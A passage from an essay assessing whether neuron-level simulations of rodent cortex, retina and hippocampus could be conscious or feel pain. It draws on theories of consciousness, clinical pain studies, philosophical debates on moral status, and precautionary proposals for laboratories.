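The trained V1 model clearly has one of the 14 properties, recurrent processing of its input. It arguably has part of a second, organised perceptual representation, which is close to what Lamme asks for. It may also have the sparse and smooth coding that some higher-order theorists want, since its cells fire sparsely and similar gratings excite overlapping groups of them. It has no global workspace, goals or body, and it does not monitor its own states.

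The simulations of the column, the whole cortex and CA1 have recurrence but few other indicators of consciousness. Taylor and colleagues' retina network learned to predict films, which resembles predictive processing, but the predictive processing indicator refers to a particular scheme in which a system passes on its prediction errors.

A fragment of a brain should score low however realistic it is. An AI agent that makes plans and acts on them would probably have more of the listed properties than any of these simulations, despite being far less like a brain. This is a strength of the method if functionalism is true, but a weakness if biological details such as active dendrites matter in themselves, because the list does not count the details that most favour the simulations.

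There is also no formula for combining the indicators. Several of them overlap, and a system with three is not three times as likely to be conscious as a system with one.

### The verdicts compared

The table applies each theory's condition for consciousness as if the theory were correct. No existing simulation meets the conditions of higher-order theories, integrated information theory, Seth's view or the subcortical theories on any reasonable reading. The result depends on interpretation when recurrent processing theory is applied to the cortical models, dendritic integration theory to the column, and global workspace theory to the whole cortex.

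| Theory | Blue Brain column | Allen Institute V1 | Whole mouse cortex | Retina | CA1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing, if any loop is enough | Met | Met | Met | Met in some | Met |
| Recurrent processing, with Lamme's further conditions | Mostly unmet | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Not met |
| Global workspace | Not met | Not met | Anatomy only | Not met | Not met |
| Higher-order | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
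| Dendritic integration | Partly met | Not met, except on a loose reading | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Integrated information, on ordinary computers | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Seth's biological naturalism | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Subcortical theories | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

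## Whether anything in them could feel good or bad

Even if one of the simulations has some experience, that experience might not feel good or bad. Most of the relevant evidence concerns pain. Doctors have studied how pain changes when disease damages the cortex or electrodes stimulate it.

### How bad it feels and how strong it is

Pain has a sensory part, which includes its location, strength and quality, such as burning or stabbing. It also has an affective part, which is how bad it feels. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (*Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, 2015) explained the difference to their patient by comparing pain to a radio. A listener can say how loud the radio is and, separately, how much the sound bothers them.

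The intensity and unpleasantness of pain usually rise and fall together, but not always. In 1997, Pierre Rainville and colleagues used hypnotic suggestion to make painfully hot water feel more or less unpleasant, while people's ratings of the pain's intensity changed little. Activity changed in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere, but not in the primary somatosensory cortex, the area that the Blue Brain models represent.

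Many neuroscientists link the sensory part of pain to the somatosensory cortex, and the affective part to the anterior cingulate and the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. *Opioid and Cannabinoid Systems in Pain* describes patients with damage to the somatosensory cortex who could not tell where a painful stimulus was or whether it was hot or cold, but still felt something "clearly unpleasant" coming vaguely from the limb.

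Pain asymbolia looks like the reverse. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described it in 1928 in a woman who hardly reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her. Doctors have reported only about 30 cases, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*. One patient said of a painful stimulus, "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me".

In 1988, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues gave electric shocks to three people with asymbolia. The patients first called the shocks painful at an average of 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for healthy people. But the gap between the first painful shock and the first intolerable one was several times larger in the patients. The usual interpretation is that they felt pain without its unpleasantness.

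Griffith and Kind (2023) doubt in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* that patients with pain asymbolia felt pain at all. Many had trouble understanding or producing speech, so their descriptions are unreliable. Some denied that anything hurt, even when a needle drew blood. Duval and Klein (2025) reply in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain* that these reasons are fairly weak, and that the dispute depends partly on how neurologists should classify the condition. Klein had argued in *What pain asymbolia really shows* that the patients feel pain but have lost the capacity to care about their bodies. If he is right, a sensation of pain might not matter to a simulated cortical column either, since it has no body to care about.

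The case of Roger, a patient studied by Feinstein and colleagues, makes it risky to argue that a simulation can't suffer because it has no insula or anterior cingulate. A viral infection had destroyed about 90 per cent of his insula, 99 per cent of his anterior cingulate and all of his amygdala, a structure involved in fear. When the researchers put his hand in water at 0 °C, he pulled it out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. In three of four trials, his pain rating reached the top of the scale.

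Roger kept his brainstem, his thalamus and most of his somatosensory cortex, so the somatosensory cortex might have made the pain feel bad. Some patients still felt something unpleasant after damage to it, which suggests that it isn't necessary, but it might be one of several regions that can each make pain feel bad.

### What stimulating the cortex feels like

Electrical stimulation gives more direct evidence of what activity in a region can produce. Over 12 years, doctors stimulated the cortex of 164 people 4,160 times, through electrodes implanted to prepare for epilepsy surgery. Only 1.4 per cent of the stimulations caused pain, all of them in or near the posterior insula and none in the primary somatosensory cortex.

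Stimulating this area usually produces feelings of touch or temperature. In *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation* (2025), three men paralysed by spinal injuries adjusted the current until it felt like touching various virtual objects. Later, without seeing the objects, they matched the sensations to them more often than chance.

These results are limited because a crude current may not reproduce the pattern of firing that occurs when something hurts. Stimulating the anterior cingulate did not hurt either, although it is active during pain. But stimulating the patients' somatosensory cortex rarely caused pain even though it was connected to a brain that could feel it. The same tissue without the rest of the brain seems even less likely to produce pain.

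### A touch on a simulated limb

The later Blue Brain model includes the rat's hindlimb area but not the barrel field, which handles the large whiskers. Isbister and colleagues nevertheless tested it with whisker signals. They activated 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the artificial thalamic fibres leading to one column, with spike times based on recordings from living animals whose whiskers had moved or touched something. These signals represent touch rather than injury, and if the column felt anything, the best guess from the stimulation studies is a brief touch that was neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

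Activity in the somatosensory cortex can apparently make a mouse feel something bad. In *Primary somatosensory cortex bidirectionally modulates sensory gain and nociceptive behavior* (2023), Ziegler, Folkard and colleagues used light to activate layer 6 cells that send axons to the thalamus, in the hindlimb area of the mouse cortex. With nothing touching the paw, 9 of 11 mice lifted it and 6 shook it. Mice also avoided a chamber where the light came on, more strongly than control mice whose cells did not respond to light.

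Recordings suggested that the layer 6 cells had this effect by strengthening the thalamus's responses to touch and suppressing layer 5, which sends signals to many deeper parts of the brain. Suppressing layer 5 directly also made the mice more sensitive and caused avoidance. Activating it reduced their sensitivity, even when a paw was inflamed.

The somatosensory cortex may therefore increase or reduce pain largely by acting on other regions. In the Blue Brain models, signals from layers 5 and 6 do not reach a thalamus or brainstem, so they cannot have these effects. The experiment leaves some doubt, because activating layer 6 also strengthened signals in the upper layers of the cortex, which the models do include.

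The simulation of the whole mouse cortex is a better candidate for good or bad feelings than the Blue Brain models, because it includes an insula and an anterior cingulate. *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping* (2026) reports that stimulating the front of the insula in people can cause anxiety or feelings in the internal organs. But the simulated insula receives no signals from a body, and the simulation lacks the deeper structures that Roger still had.

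### Sight, and anxiety in the hippocampus

There is even less reason to expect valence in a simulation of V1. When doctors stimulate this area, people see phosphenes, which they don't usually describe as pleasant or unpleasant in themselves. Whether a sight is frightening or beautiful seems to depend on how the rest of the brain processes it. For example, some cells in a mouse's retina respond strongly to a dark shape growing overhead, and the mouse runs for shelter. The signals that trigger the escape pass through the superior colliculus, in the midbrain. A retina simulation may reproduce the cells' response, but it has no midbrain to process the shape as a threat.

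CA1 is more closely connected with bad feelings. In rodents, the ventral end of the hippocampus, which corresponds to the front end in people, affects anxiety more than the dorsal end does. Researchers often test anxiety with a raised maze that has two walled arms and two open ones, which mice tend to avoid. Jessica Jimenez and colleagues reported in 2018 that many cells in ventral CA1 fired more when mice were in the open arms. Many of these cells send axons to the lateral hypothalamus, which helps control arousal and basic drives. Stimulating those axons made mice avoid exposed places more, and silencing them had the opposite effect.

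Other axons from ventral CA1 reach the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex. The 2024 rat model covers the full length of CA1, including the ventral end, but none of these targets. Its simulated cells could fire exactly as CA1 cells do in an anxious rat without making anything tense or ready to flee. Anxiety might still partly consist of activity in CA1 itself, but the evidence from mice concerns CA1's effects on other regions. CA1 also carries information about places and events, so a burst of firing there may be unrelated to fear.

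### Bursting, silencing and lesions

Some experiments on the simulations would sound alarming if researchers did them to a conscious animal. At one extreme combination of settings, cells throughout Isbister and colleagues' network fired together in bursts, a pattern the researchers said might be characteristic of epilepsy. In other runs, they injected current to silence the excitatory cells of layer 4, or cut those cells' connections to the layers above. The Allen Institute's planned studies of epilepsy and Alzheimer's disease would spread seizures or damage through its whole-cortex simulation.

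What people feel during a seizure depends heavily on where it occurs.

| Seizure | What people typically report |
|---|---|
| In the somatosensory cortex | Tingling or numbness, sometimes spreading along a limb; occasionally pain |
| In the visual cortex | Coloured spots or flashing lights |
| In or near the hippocampus | A rising feeling in the stomach, déjà vu or fear |
| In the front of the insula, in rare cases | Intense bliss |
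| Absence seizure, involving both hemispheres | Nothing; the person may not know it happened |

Abnormally synchronised firing can therefore accompany terror, bliss, a tingling hand or no reported experience. The fear in some seizures near the hippocampus probably arises because activity spreads to the amygdala, which the CA1 models lack. The table gives no reason to think that the bursts in the Blue Brain network would feel bad, and if they felt like anything, tingling would be a better guess than pain.

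Reports are less informative about seizures that impair awareness. A person may stare, fumble with their clothes or cry out, and afterwards remember nothing. They may have been unconscious, or felt something and forgotten it. Convulsions can also leave people injured, exhausted and afraid of the next seizure, but a simulation has no muscles to strain and does not fear being run again.

Simulated lesions are even weaker evidence of suffering. Brain tissue has no pain receptors, and surgeons can cut into an awake patient's cortex without causing pain there. Silencing layer 4 in the Blue Brain model mainly weakened the responses of cells in layers 2 and 3. If the model had experiences, silencing the layer might make them fainter or change them, but it would not hurt as a wound does.

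Alzheimer's disease causes great distress, largely because people become confused, lose abilities and no longer recognise their surroundings. The whole-cortex simulation has no memories or abilities to lose. Deleting some of its synapses could reproduce the damage to the network without reproducing these causes of distress.

### Vulcans and blobs

Valence might not be necessary for moral status, which a being has if it matters morally for its own sake. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers imagines Vulcans who, unlike those in *Star Trek*, have no emotions at all. They are conscious and can see, think and act, but they never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or sadness. They still pursue goals, such as advancing science, because they judge these goals important. Chalmers thinks it would be "monstrous" to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive.

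Chalmers supports this intuition by considering people with an extremely narrow range of feeling. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is hard to see why losing the last trace of feeling would make them matter much less. If they matter less, people who feel things weakly matter less than people who feel them strongly, which he finds unacceptable.

Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, defends the sentientist view that moral status requires the capacity for pleasure or displeasure. Chalmers objects that it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan, a conscious being without that capacity, for a slightly shorter commute. Smithies replies that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest for that reason, although a rainforest has no welfare, and that killing a Vulcan might likewise be wrong because of what other beings lose. Chalmers answers that killing the Vulcan would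 be about as bad even if nobody else lost anything.

Smithies and Chalmers also disagree about whether Vulcans really want anything. Smithies argues that a desire gives a reason to act only if its owner is disposed to feel pleased or displeased about what happens. He borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees, though not in order to hear anything. The urge makes him act but gives him no good reason to. Chalmers thinks Vulcans are different because they have reasons for their goals. He also points out that neuroscientists distinguish wanting from liking and think each can occur without the other.

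The simulations have no goals and probably no thoughts, so they have much less than a Vulcan does. They are closer to another of the philosophers' examples, a blob on the ocean floor that has only occasional experiences of brightness. A simulated V1 would be much like this blob if it experienced the gratings it was shown.

Smithies says that nothing can go well or badly for a blob that is completely indifferent to what it sees and even to its own survival. He says he would not prefer to spend a permanent coma with a monotonous tune in his head. On his view, a simulated V1 that saw gratings without caring about them would not be a welfare subject, however vividly it saw them.

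Chalmers is confident that a capacity for pleasure or pain is enough for moral status, and fairly confident that conscious thought or conscious agency is. He leans towards giving partial moral status to a being with only sensory experience, but admits that his intuition is much weaker here. If he is right and the V1 model is conscious, it might matter morally to some extent.

It would still be unclear how anyone could harm the model. If experience is good for it regardless of its attitudes, the obvious harm would be ending the run, and showing it more gratings would benefit it. Few people would find that a convincing reason to run the simulation longer. Smithies would say this reasoning confuses the value of experience existing in the world with what is good for the one having it.

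Luke Roelofs has proposed an intermediate view, on which moral status requires conscious states that can motivate action, whether or not they feel good or bad. This view could include Vulcans, who have goals but no good or bad feelings, while excluding a simulated column with no goals. Chalmers worries that it might also exclude beings that think but have no motivation, though he doubts such beings are possible.

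Some philosophers also think a being could have interests without consciousness. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI agents may have wellbeing because their desires can be satisfied, or because they can have other goods, such as knowledge. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit rejects their argument. In *Sentientism still under threat*, Kammerer (2024) argues that consciousness probably has no special moral importance.

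Even on these views, the present simulations would not easily count as welfare subjects. On a common account, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The trained V1 model sorts images correctly, but it does not act to obtain anything, and nothing in it works like a belief about how to obtain something. Its accuracy might count as knowledge on a very loose definition, but so would the accuracy of software that reads postcodes on envelopes.

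## How much precaution the present simulations call for

The evidence against sentience in these simulations is fairly strong but not conclusive, so the people who run them have to decide how careful to be. Philosophers have proposed rules ranging from treating a simulated animal like a real one to banning some of the research. They wrote most of these rules for whole animals or advanced AI, and the rules require much less when the system is a piece of cortex with no body.

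### Virtual painkillers

Sandberg advises treating an emulated animal like the real one unless there is evidence against doing so, a rule he calls the "principle of assuming the most". He told Live Science that this might mean giving it virtual painkillers or leaving out its pain systems. He told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers could work much better than real ones because the programmer can omit the signals that correspond to pain.

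The Blue Brain and Allen Institute models have no pain signals, so they already meet the precaution of leaving such signals out, though only by accident. Beyond that, their operators owe them only what people owe a severed block of living cortex, which at present is very little.

Switching off a simulation also differs from killing an animal. Sandberg argues that death is bad partly because it irreversibly ends experience and identity, whereas an emulation can be stopped and later restored from a backup. Even without a backup, modellers can usually recompute a run from its settings and random seeds.

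### A realistic possibility of sentience

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) calls a system a sentience candidate if there is evidence of a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and that evidence is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. A system that falls short is an investigation priority if more research could plausibly make it a candidate and people already treat it in ways that might then matter.

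Precautions for a candidate should be proportionate to the risk. Birch suggests that a panel of citizens judge each proposed measure. They would ask whether it is permissible in principle, whether it reduces the risk enough, whether a less harmful measure would do, and whether it is consistent with how people handle similar risks.

Birch would count a complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of a mouse as a candidate if it moved around a real or virtual environment and behaved in the ways that make living mice candidates. The present simulations don't behave in these ways. They also fail the second condition, because nobody knows what would be good or bad for a simulated V1, so nobody could design a precaution for it. The strongest case for an investigation priority is the simulation of the whole mouse cortex, since adding the missing parts of the brain might turn it into a candidate. There is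 almost no reason to make the retina simulations a priority.

Birch's standard depends on which theories of consciousness people take seriously. Lakhany points out that Birch accepts as reasonable the view that all living things are conscious, but then requires evidence that is irrelevant on that view. Including the view would make every plant a candidate for consciousness and leave the standard unable to guide anyone, but excluding it means taking a side. The same difficulty arises with the view that any recurrent loop is conscious, but a standard that protected every program with a loop would be useless to a laboratory.

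Żuradzki wants a better justification for Birch's view that not overlooking sentience should take priority. Excessive caution about brain simulations could also cause suffering if it led researchers to use more animals.

### A ban until 2050

In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or indirectly and knowingly risks" creating artificial consciousness. He argues that nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons, and that conscious machines might suffer in enormous numbers, with no way to undo it. Since there is no good theory of consciousness or suffering, nobody can calculate the risk. He also wants funding for research on artificial suffering, the results of which could lead governments to lift the ban early or extend it.

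Whether Metzinger's proposed ban would cover the present simulations depends on the word "knowingly". A modeller who is sure that a simulated column feels nothing does not knowingly risk making it conscious. Birch objects that a drunk driver who believes he is driving safely is still reckless. But if Metzinger dropped the word, he would have to specify which research is dangerous, and Birch doubts that anyone understands sentience well enough to do so. Birch leans towards letting research continue while people develop codes of practice, although he thinks a moratorium deserves discussion.

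Metzinger's own account of suffering also gives a reason to exempt these models from his proposed moratorium. He argues that a system can suffer only if it meets several conditions, including having a conscious model of itself to which it attributes the suffering. None of the present simulations has a self-model, so someone who accepts his account could allow them to run and still oppose giving them one. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects the moratorium as it stands, arguing that it rests on a category error.

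### Chances too small to count

Another response is that some probabilities are too small to affect what people should do. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) assume that a system merits moral consideration if the evidence gives a non-negligible probability that it has interests. Without such a limit, a critic could demand that a laboratory stop work because of a one-in-a-trillion chance that its model suffers a trillion times as intensely as a mouse.

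Any exact threshold below which a chance of sentience can be ignored is arbitrary. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any chance below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day. Nobody can say with confidence whether the chance that a simulated cortical column is sentient is above or below that figure.

Ignoring small risks one at a time can also be a mistake. A driver is very unlikely to crash on a given trip, but the risk adds up over thousands of trips. Simulations are different if the main uncertainty is whether functionalism is true, because the answer is the same for every run. A thousand runs would then have about the same probability of causing suffering as one run, but would cause a thousand times as much suffering if functionalism were true. Laboratories should therefore consider their runs together.

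A better reason not to stop the present research over a remote chance of suffering is that there is little evidence that anything the column felt would be bad. There is also a remote chance that it feels good, which would count in favour of more runs.

### Fifteen minutes of simulated cortex

A rough calculation shows how much is at stake. Expected harm can be written as

H = p · r · T

where p is the probability that the system can suffer and T is the simulated time in seconds. The intensity r is how bad the system feels on average, with 1 as the average for a laboratory mouse over an ordinary day. If p is 0.9 for the mouse, its day of 86,400 seconds gives

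H = 0.9 × 1 × 86,400 = 77,760

*Topology of synaptic connectivity constrains neuronal stimulus representation* describes a 900-second run of a Blue Brain model with 219,422 neurons. The simulated cortex was stimulated through 2,170 artificial thalamic fibres, in eight patterns of 75 milliseconds each. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this network can suffer and that, if it can, it feels as bad as the mouse does. Then H is 0.001 × 1 × 900 = 0.9, the same as for one second of the mouse's day.

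| Probability that the network can suffer | Expected harm | Equivalent part of the mouse's day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0009 | 1 millisecond |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | 1 second |
| Certain | 900 | About 17 minutes |

The answer is a guess because it is proportional to the probability, which is itself a guess. The table is still useful because it shows that the answer would be only 17 minutes even if the network were certain to suffer. Even then, the network would have to suffer about 86 times as intensely as the mouse for the run to be as bad as the mouse's whole day.

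The calculation uses simulated time because a slower computer would go through the same states and, if functionalism is true, presumably produce the same experience. Using clock time would give a much larger answer. In *Thalamic control of sensory processing and spindles*, a detailed model of the thalamus took about 45 minutes to simulate 3.5 seconds, about 770 times slower than real time. At that speed, the 900-second run would take eight days and, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, would be equivalent to about 13 minutes of the mouse's day instead of one second.

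Slow computers also limit the total. At 1 in 1,000, a laboratory would need 86,400 such runs, or 900 days of simulated time, to match one day of one mouse. Fugaku takes up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of the whole mouse cortex, so simulating 900 days at that speed would occupy nearly the entire machine for almost 80 years. Faster hardware, or thousands of laboratories running their own copies, would raise the total.

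### Neurons and intensity

Counting neurons seems to be a poor way to estimate intensity. The Blue Brain network has about 0.3 per cent as many neurons as a mouse's brain, so scaling by neuron count would reduce the one second to about 3 milliseconds. But by the same method, CerebroSim, with 86 billion neurons, would suffer as intensely as 1,200 mice, even though its neurons are very simple and their connections are mostly generic.

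Evidence from people also weighs against using neuron counts this way. The cerebellum contains about four fifths of the neurons in a human brain, yet people born without one can still feel pain. If a modeller replaced every simulated neuron with two identical ones and halved the strength of their outgoing connections, the network would have twice as many neurons but the same pattern of activity. It is hard to see why any pain in it would be twice as bad.

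Sandberg has raised concerns about CyberChild, a simulated infant with only 21 neurons in each brain region. He thought its many connected regions made it in some ways more organism-like than Spaun, a problem-solving model with 2.5 million neurons. Birch similarly advises basing precautions on signs of sentience rather than on brain size or intelligence.

### The animals behind the models

The animals that supply a simulation's data are a much larger welfare concern than the simulation itself. The Blue Brain team needed slices of rodent brain, which researchers get by killing the animal. The later test of the Allen Institute's V1 model used recordings from 44 mice. If each mouse spent one ordinary day in the experiment, the expected harm was about 3.8 million times that of the 900-second run, given a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulation can be harmed. Not all of that harm is attributable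 to the model, because researchers also used the recordings for other studies.

Simulations might eventually spare animals. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of a talk by Sandberg, describes a perfect emulation as the ideal laboratory animal. If a series of runs spared one mouse one day of its present life in a laboratory, that benefit would outweigh the harm of 86 runs of 900 seconds each, even if the network were certain to suffer as much as the mouse. If the chance of such suffering were 1 in 1,000, the benefit would outweigh the expected harm of 86,400 runs.

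Simulations are not guaranteed to reduce animal experiments. Gizmodo reported Sandberg's point that developing accurate simulations will probably require animal tests first. Researchers may also want to confirm a simulation's predictions in living tissue, so a successful model can lead to new animal experiments. Still, a precaution that made simulation slow or expensive could easily do more harm than the runs it prevented would have done.

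### What the rules cover

The European Union's 2010 directive on animals in research protects living vertebrates, including some larvae and fetuses, and cephalopods such as octopuses. Killing an animal only for its tissue does not count as an experimental procedure, although the directive regulates how people do it. The directive does not count the tissue or a computer program as an animal. It requires researchers to use a satisfactory method without live animals wherever possible, which favours simulation.

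The Blue Brain Project was based in Switzerland, where taking cells or organs from a live animal for research counts as an animal experiment. But Swiss law does not protect the cells afterwards, or a simulation built from measurements of them.

Extending animal law to software would not necessarily help. Chomanski points out that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most, and simulated rodents might be excluded too. He quotes the philosopher John Basl's complaint that research on artificial consciousness has no oversight designed to protect its subjects. Ethics boards could provide that oversight, but Chomanski finds little solid evidence that they would provide it effectively.

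Some modellers regard this freedom as an advantage. Bradley and Saad cite a 2024 paper on a simulation of Parkinson's disease, which remarks in passing that virtual interventions have no limitations, unlike experiments on people. The remark is reasonable for a model that is very unlikely to feel anything, but it would be a poor rule for simulations in general.

The Human Brain Project, a European programme that began in 2013 under Henry Markram, had an ethics division. At a conference in Montreal, the neuroscientist Albert Gjedde asked Markram whether he would be allowed to turn off a simulated brain that became conscious. Markram didn't say yes or no, but replied that the rights of a future simulation were "a topic in the ethics part" of the project, according to The McGill Daily's *Simulating the human brain*.

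The ethics division did study consciousness. In 2019 Kathinka Evers, who led its work on philosophy, worked with Cyriel Pennartz and Michele Farisco to publish a list of indicators of consciousness in animals and machines. Several of these indicators are abilities that show in behaviour, such as pursuing goals and remembering events. The present simulations lack these abilities, so the indicators give little reason to worry about switching a simulation off.

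### Changes that call for a new assessment

A simulation needs a new assessment when a change removes an important reason for thinking it feels nothing, but not every time it gains neurons.

Connecting a simulated cortex to a simulated thalamus, with signals in both directions, would be such a change. The cortical models lack this loop, which is one of the best reasons to doubt that they have experiences. Modellers already have some of the parts. The thalamus model that took 45 minutes to run represents both waking and sleep, but it receives random spikes in place of input from the cortex. Modellers could replace the random spikes with spikes from a simulated column and send the thalamic output back to the column.

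Giving a simulation a body to control would also justify a new assessment, because researchers could then compare its behaviour with an animal's. According to Birch, the OpenWorm project connected a simple model of a worm's 302 neurons to a Lego robot in 2014. The robot stopped when its nose was stimulated, although nobody had programmed it to. Birch thinks researchers should take such behaviour at face value in a neuron-by-neuron emulation, because the emulation can't have learned from human writing how to seem sentient. The evidence is weaker if engineers trained the network to produce the behaviour.

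A simulation would call for more precaution if its neuromodulators responded to events than if they were set at a fixed dose. Under Birch's rule for lab-grown brain tissue, the tissue becomes a sentience candidate if it has a working brainstem, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking. In *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, Birch explains that people widely agree a brain-dead person is not sentient, and that present organoids also lack a working brainstem. Ramaswamy and colleagues have already added acetylcholine's effects on cells and synapses to the Blue Brain column, but a modeller would still need to add a system that changes the dose as the simulation's situation changes.

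Learning during a run would matter if it changed what the simulation did. A simulated animal might start to avoid a place where it had received a damage signal, or accept the signal only for a large reward. Birch treats such avoidance and trade-offs as warning signs in simulated creatures, particularly if nobody designed the behaviour in. Synaptic changes in a simulated cortical column that has no behaviour would matter much less.

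Circuits for reward and threat bear most directly on whether an experience could feel good or bad. Adding an amygdala, or the midbrain areas that process pain, would remove much of the reason to expect any experience to be neutral. In *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal*, Benitez, Pennartz and Senn propose building artificial agents without the affective part of pain. Modellers could follow this advice in most studies of vision or touch. A simulation for testing painkillers might need the circuits for the affective part of pain, and it should then be reviewed like an animal experiment.

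### What laboratories can do now

Birch argues that regulation should go beyond what the risks of current technology call for, in case a breakthrough leaves no time for debate. For the present simulations, this need not take much work. A laboratory can record the simulated time of each run, the background drive and neuromodulator settings, the connected brain regions, and whether synapses could change. Most of this is already in the files that start a run. Adding up the simulated time across runs would show how quickly exposure is growing.

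The laboratory can also name a reviewer from outside the modelling team to check the record once a year and before any of the changes above. Birch suggests that research teams whose projects might create a sentience candidate explain in writing why the likely benefits justify the risks, and immediately publish any behaviour that would count as a sign of sentience in an animal. For a simulated retina, a paragraph in the methods section would be enough explanation.

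Agreed tests of how closely a model matches its original would also help reviewers. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) recommends a minimum set of standard tests for emulated people, covering neural activity and skills. A smaller set for pieces of cortex could start with measurements that laboratories already make, such as firing rates, currents at each depth, and responses to images that are new to the model.
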